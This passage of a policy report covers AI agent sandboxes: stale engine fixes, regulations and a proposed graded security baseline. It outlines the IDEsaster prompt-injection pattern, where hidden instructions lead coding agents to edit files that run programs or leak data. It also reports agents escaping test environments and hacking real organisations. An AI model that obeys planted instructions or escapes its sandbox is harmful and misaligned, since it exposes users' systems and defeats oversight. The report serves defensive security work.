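An abandoned product can fall behind within days. If another product had pinned the newest Cloud Hypervisor on 18 February, the day of VibeBox's last commit, and then stopped updating, it would have missed the February fix by two days and also missed the May fix.

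How much this matters depends on where the engine comes from. Apple's updates still improve isolation software built into macOS after a sandbox's developer has gone, but they don't improve an engine that the sandbox downloads at a set version. In both cases, nobody repairs the sandbox's own code, which decides what files and credentials the agent can use.

Daytona's open-source version has been in a similar position since June 2026, when the company stopped updating it. People who run it can still get new versions of runc from Docker, but they can't expect fixes to Daytona's own code, including the setting that turns on privileged mode.

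Users may not notice that a sandbox has been abandoned, because the agent's commands still run and a vulnerability scanner may find nothing if no researcher has examined the product. A careful user can check VibeBox's public history before installing it. With a closed product, users may not find out until the company stops answering them.

### One kind of flaw, fixed tool by tool

The flaws described so far were in shared engines, where one upstream fix can serve every product. But in December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed IDEsaster, a group of more than 30 flaws spread across many AI coding tools, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Cline. Of these flaws, 24 received their own CVE.

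The attacks followed the same general pattern in each tool. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The agent then uses its ordinary permissions to change a file, and a long-standing feature of the code editor reacts to the change by running a program or sending data out. These features had seemed safe when only the developer could trigger them, but an agent that edits files by itself can trigger them too.

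Each tool's makers had decided separately which files the agent could change without asking, so no single upstream project could fix this for everyone. Each had to receive a report, work out how it applied to their tool and release an update. Several of the tools are based on the editor Visual Studio Code, but that did not help much because the decisions about the agent were in each tool's own code.

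Docker's and E2B's sandboxes each left keys where the agent's code could read them, and fixing one product does not fix the other.

### Duplication or update policy

These delays may happen because there are too many products. If builders had made five sandboxes instead of more than forty, fewer teams would have to notice each engine fix and pass it on. Alternatively, the delay may depend on each product's update policy, however many competitors it has.

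Ubuntu's two runc packages allow a fairly clean comparison because they had the same distributor, the same engine and the same three November flaws. One package got the fixes and the other did not, and the number of sandbox products on the market had nothing to do with that difference. Daytona's two installation routes support the same conclusion, since both installed the same product.

A little arithmetic shows why policy matters so much. Suppose a product updates its engine every T days, and fixes come out at random times. A fix then waits T/2 days on average and T days at most:

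| Update policy | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Security releases on the day they appear | 0 days | 0 days |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| No schedule | until someone acts | no limit |

How long users wait for a fix depends on their sandbox's update policy, not on how many sandboxes exist. If arrakis had updated every 30 days, its users would have waited at most 30 days for the February fix, however many rivals it had. Under its actual policy, all sandbox users would have gone without the fix for at least 90 days if arrakis had been the only sandbox.

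Duplication does increase the work. Forty products that each update monthly need 480 updates a year, and somebody has to test each one. A small project is more likely to skip updates or lose its only maintainer, so many small projects may mean more bad policies. Five products are too few to show whether that happens, particularly as each uses a different engine. A better test would compare several products that use the same engine, such as the hosted services on Firecracker, but outsiders would need to know which versions they run.

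On this evidence, update policy is probably the main cause of delay when the flaw is in a shared engine. Automating updates would also take less work than merging products. A program can check for new engine releases, update the pinned version and run the product's tests, and a person can then approve the result. Tests of saved sandboxes would need particular care because Firecracker's updates often affect snapshots.

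Duplication explains the flaws in products' own code much better. Forty separately written credential handlers may need forty reports and forty fixes, and even a product with an excellent policy for updating its engine has to write its own fix. If the products shared that code, its maintainers could fix a flaw once, although every product would still have to install the new version.

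## Whether a minimum security baseline can be agreed

Even if forty teams keep writing their own credential handling, they could agree on a security baseline, a list of the minimum protections each sandbox should have by default.

A baseline for network access, for example, would require a newly installed sandbox to block sites that the agent does not need, before the user changed any settings. Other documents that people call standards do different things. An interface standard such as OpenSandbox defines how a program sends a sandbox the request to block a website. A best-practice guide advises operators to block the sites that the agent does not need. A certificate records that somebody checked one version of a sandbox against the baseline on one date.

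A baseline is only useful if people can test it, so each requirement needs to name the setup, the action to try and the result that counts as a pass. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a sandbox has "strong isolation", but they would probably agree on whether a program inside a fresh installation can contact an unlisted website.

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends writing requirements as "enforceable claims, not a technology label", and pairs each claim with evidence. For a claim that no direct network traffic can leave the sandbox, the evidence is a test in which outgoing traffic fails. For limits on memory and processes, it is a test that tries to exhaust both. Some requirements concern the sandbox's maker, such as how quickly it delivers security fixes, which a reviewer can check against release dates.

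### What governments and foundations have published

In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released free sandbox software for people who test agents for dangerous abilities. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* grades isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host machine and the network. It offers containers for simple tests and full virtual machines for high-risk ones, but leaves the choice to the people responsible for each evaluation. Use is voluntary, but several organisations have adopted it. According to UK AISI, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial because features such as secure sandboxes would have taken months to build.

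In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Other developers reported similar escapes. The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA then issued voluntary guidance in October (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

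NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September.) The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their task needs, limiting the network to a strict list of addresses "where possible", and building ways to stop an agent quickly. "Where possible" is sensible in advice but would make a poor test, because a developer could always argue that a stricter list was not possible.

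Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published a similar guide, *Securing AI testing environments*, in November. It recommends short-lived credentials and practice runs of emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The guide covers high-risk testing and explicitly excludes production systems, where most sandbox customers run their agents.

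Six agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have issued broader advice for ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. The agencies name "the immaturity of relevant standards" as one of the risks. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated the call for sandboxing and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In December, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reported new Canadian federal recommendations on limiting what agents can reach.

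NIST is also working on overlays, which are closer to a baseline. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use, to one kind of technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, change them, add guidance and fill in values. For example, one control requires organisations to install security updates within a period they set themselves. An overlay for agents could set that period at 30 days, which would give every organisation using it the same deadline to be checked against.

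NIST plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but as of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered a draft outline only for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. The finished overlays will also be optional, since NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that NIST has asked the public how to measure the security of agents, so the measurements are not settled either.

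OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. One of the ten risks is an agent running unexpected code. The list helps developers decide what to worry about, but it does not specify how a sandbox should behave when first installed.

OpenSandbox's protocol sets no minimum protections either, because the Agentic AI Foundation leaves isolation to each runtime.

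| Document | Scope | Binding | Sets product defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's toolkit | evaluations of agents | no | no |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | training and evaluation of highly capable agents | no | no |
| Six-agency advice | organisations that build or use agents | no | no |
| Australian testing guide | high-risk tests of AI in cybersecurity | no | no |
| NIST's overlays | five uses of AI, two of them agents | no | not yet written for agents |
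| OWASP's list | risks in agent applications | no | no |
| OpenSandbox's protocol | requests to create and use sandboxes | only for projects that adopt it | no |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU | yes | yes, in general terms |

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers many sandboxes, though it was not written with agents in mind. A maker must assess its product's risks and then meet the general requirements that apply to it. The product must come with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, expose as little as possible to attack, and record relevant internal activity. The maker must supply free security updates, normally for at least five years, keep a list of the software's main components, and publish an address for reporting vulnerabilities.

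Under the Act's timetable, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Makers do not have to report a flaw that nobody is exploiting, so the duties now in force would do little about delays like the 90 days at arrakis. From December 2027, makers will also have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay". The Act does not set a number of days, so regulators and courts may have to decide how long a fix can take.

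The Act is stricter for some products, including hypervisors and "container runtime systems". An outside body must generally assess these products, though makers of open-source versions can assess their own if they publish the technical documentation. This category could include engines such as Firecracker and runc, and perhaps sandboxes whose main function is to run virtual machines. It would not include a coding agent just because the agent contains such an engine.

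It is harder to tell whether the Act covers hosted sandboxes. It covers remote processing that a maker provides and that its product needs to perform one of its functions, so it would probably cover the maker's servers behind a laptop sandbox's cloud mode. A service that customers reach only over the internet generally falls under a different EU law, the NIS2 directive, which puts security duties on cloud companies but does not set defaults for their products. Many hosted providers fall between these two cases because their customers download a small software library that does nothing without the service.

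Foundations have lighter duties. The Act uses the term "steward" for an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software for commercial use, and the foundation behind OpenSandbox probably qualifies. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, but it cannot be fined. The Act does not cover programmers who publish a sandbox without making money from it, so it would not help users of an abandoned weekend project such as VibeBox. A company that builds such a project into its own product has to check it first.

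The "regulatory sandboxes" in the EU's AI Act are supervised trials of AI systems, as Singh and colleagues point out, and are unrelated to isolation software.

### What the documents agree on

The table compares four of these documents: UK AISI's announcement, the technical controls and stage headings in the American practices, the summary and key actions in the Australian guide, and the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements. A dash means the material listed here does not cover the subject.

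| Subject | UK AISI | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian testing guide | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | containers up to full virtual machines, depending on risk | single-use machines where possible | a controlled environment that operators can cut off | few openings for attack and limited damage from incidents |
| Network access | graded separately | strict list where possible, through a monitored gateway | consider how agents could misuse it | no harm to other networks' services |
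| Credentials | – | only the access the task needs | short-lived and easy to revoke | protection against unauthorised access |
| Resource limits | adjustable | – | – | essential functions stay available under attack |
| Logs | – | monitor activity and keep evidence | monitor the tests | record relevant activity, with a way to opt out |
| Updates | – | – | fix vulnerabilities | free, and automatic by default where suitable |
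| Vulnerability contact | – | a channel for reporting incidents | – | a public address |

Few sandbox builders would object to any part of a baseline in which an agent has only the access its task needs, something outside the agent controls its network traffic, and people can see what the agent does and stop it.

None of the four specifies the details that decide whether a product passes, such as which kernel the agent's code may run on, how much memory it may use or how many days a fix may take. The Cyber Resilience Act covers all seven subjects, but so generally that the makers of two very different sandboxes could both claim to comply.

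Credential handling may be the most useful gap to close. wal.sh's *Five Boundaries, Four Isolations* examines Microsoft Execution Containers, an open-source sandbox that reached version 1.0 in October. Its policies block whatever the user has not allowed, and a trial mode logs what a policy would block before the user enforces it. But the sandbox cannot keep keys outside itself. Deno and microsandbox have shown this is possible, so a baseline could reasonably include it.

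### Why buyers might need a baseline

The main argument for a baseline is that buyers cannot judge for themselves how well a sandbox isolates an agent. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products out of a market.

Suppose a sound sandbox costs 8 to provide and is worth 10 to a buyer, while a leaky one costs 3 and is worth 4. Buyers cannot tell them apart and expect half to be leaky, so they pay at most 7, the average of 10 and 4. That is less than a sound sandbox costs to provide, so the makers of sound sandboxes leave the market. Only leaky sandboxes remain, and each sale creates a gain of 1 instead of 2. If a baseline excluded leaky sandboxes, buyers would pay up to 10, and the makers of sound ones would return.

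Real buyers have some information, but it can mislead them. The online guide *Agent Sandboxing* rates Daytona's isolation "High" on the grounds that each sandbox has a dedicated kernel, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not find one in the default open-source installation.

Technical skill may not be enough either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular personal assistants, including OpenClaw and two designed to be more secure. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and running the assistants safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that handled untrusted input, so an attacker who took over the input-handling code could get around the file controls.

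Pirch and colleagues also found that well-known techniques from operating-system security would prevent many of the attacks. This supports a baseline, because the baseline could require protections that already exist. But some of these agents' abilities are insecure by design, and no list of sandbox settings would fix them.

### Objections to a single list

Different jobs face different threats, so one list may be too strict for some and too weak for others. In the example above, suppose another buyer runs only trusted scripts and values either sandbox at 4. If the baseline bans the cheap one, this buyer has to pay at least 8 or go without. The list may be too weak for cyber evaluations. Kingscote wants the policies for these evaluations to change as new signals arrive, and a fixed list of defaults cannot do that.

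Lists also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 UK AISI wrote that the main concern was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, and treated models that attack their own sandboxes mostly as a subject for research. A year later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations. Requirements that name a technology would go out of date fastest, because builders keep changing the technologies they use. A requirement that "an agent cannot read files outside the project" should last much longer than one that "the sandbox uses Landlock".

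Complying with a security baseline would take a larger share of a small project's time than a large one's. Suppose testing and paperwork take ten days a year. A programmer who works on a sandbox one day a week would spend about a fifth of that time on compliance, while a company with 20 full-time developers would spend about 0.2% of theirs. Automated tests that anyone can run for free would reduce this burden, but an outside audit would not. If small projects gave up, users would have fewer experimental sandboxes to choose from, but possibly also fewer abandoned ones.

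A sandbox baseline doesn't protect people who run no sandbox, who made up about half of the agent users in Prasakis's survey. They would gain more from a rule for harnesses, such as requiring coding agents to turn on a sandbox by default, as Codex already does.

The six agencies recommend handling agent security within existing frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. That is a good reason to keep a sandbox baseline short, since those frameworks already cover matters such as staff access and incident response. However, they do not settle whether an agent's code should be able to read an API key.

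### Graded levels

Setting several levels of protection could answer the objection that jobs differ. In the example with two buyers, truthful labels would let one buy the sound sandbox and the other the cheap one. There are precedents. NIST's catalogue has separate baselines for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. In July 2026, Australia advised increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in its safeguards grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

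*Agent Sandboxing* shows how security levels can be poorly defined. It uses four tiers: operating-system rules, containers, microVMs and cloud-hosted sandboxes. The last tier describes where a sandbox runs, and a hosted product could use any of the other three. The guide puts gVisor in the container tier, with "Medium" isolation, but rates it "High" elsewhere. Levels based on engine type would also miss weakened setups such as Daytona's privileged mode.

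It would be safer to define each level by what the sandbox prevents, and to rate each product at its lowest level on any requirement. E2B has strong isolation but lets the agent read credentials, so an average score would hide that weakness. The table illustrates this approach, based on the documents and failures described so far. The numbers of days are assumptions.

| Requirement | Level 1: a developer's own project | Level 2: untrusted code | Level 3: many customers, or cyber evaluations |
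|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | no access to files outside the project | also, no direct access to the host's kernel | also, a second layer that does not share the first one's flaws |
| Network | only listed addresses | the same | also, a monitored gateway outside the sandbox |
| Credentials | code inside cannot read real keys | also, keys expire quickly | also, separate keys for each customer or test |
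| Resources | one sandbox cannot freeze the host | the same | also, one customer cannot slow down another |
| Logs | the agent cannot alter them | the same | also, alerts that can stop the agent |
| Security fixes | within 30 days | within 14 days | within 7 days |
| Who checks | the maker, with public tests | an outside tester | an outside team that tries to break out |

Every product at every level would also publish its engine version and an address for reporting vulnerabilities. On 21 May 2026, E2B's self-hosted software had gone 44 days without a security fix and arrakis had gone 90, so both would have failed even the first level's requirement on security fixes, although both use microVMs.

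With levels, vendors would compete to advertise the highest one, and cautious buyers might pay for protection they do not need. Level 3 also requires enough skilled, independent testers. Johnson reports that critics already think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations to check their systems.

### Who could set the minimum

Foundations could act fastest. The Agentic AI Foundation could attach security tests to OpenSandbox and let only products that pass use a label. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation set a close precedent by requiring companies to run a public set of tests and submit the results before calling a product certified Kubernetes. Security tests would be more contentious than the Kubernetes tests, which check whether products work alike. The Agentic AI Foundation's members include sandbox makers, who would have reason to choose requirements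 that their own products already meet.

Large buyers have more power over vendors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both customers of Daytona, and either could demand test results before renewing a contract. Governments can do the same through security rules. Australia has been adding AI controls to its government security manual, as IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes, and NIST's planned overlays could become purchasing conditions in the United States. Smaller customers would benefit if vendors gave everyone the same defaults. However, buyers have no influence over free tools.

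Insurers could offer cheaper cover to companies that use good sandboxes. They have done this with other new technology. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for the tests of electrical equipment that led to Underwriters Laboratories. Those insurers could count fires to judge the risk. The risk from agent sandboxes is harder to judge because they are new, many failures stay private, and a policyholder can change the settings the day after an inspection. Insurers are therefore more likely to adopt someone else's security baseline than to write the first one.

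Only regulators can impose a baseline on vendors who don't want to take part, and the EU has started to do so. The European Commission has asked the EU's standards bodies to write standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, including one for hypervisors and container runtimes. Once the Commission accepts a standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers. Of the existing projects, this is the most likely to produce testable requirements with legal force, though they would cover hypervisors and container runtimes more than the policies and credential handling where most sandbox failures have happened.

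Britain's rules for internet-connected devices suggest how these bodies could work together, and how long it might take. The government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in 2018, and a European standard followed in 2020. The law that took effect in April 2024 made only three points compulsory: no shared default passwords, a public contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and a stated minimum period for security updates. A similarly short list for sandboxes might require a closed network, keys the agent cannot read, and a published engine version. Most of the requirements in the table above would be left to voluntary levels, but a small project could meet the compulsory ones, and anyone could check most of them in an afternoon.
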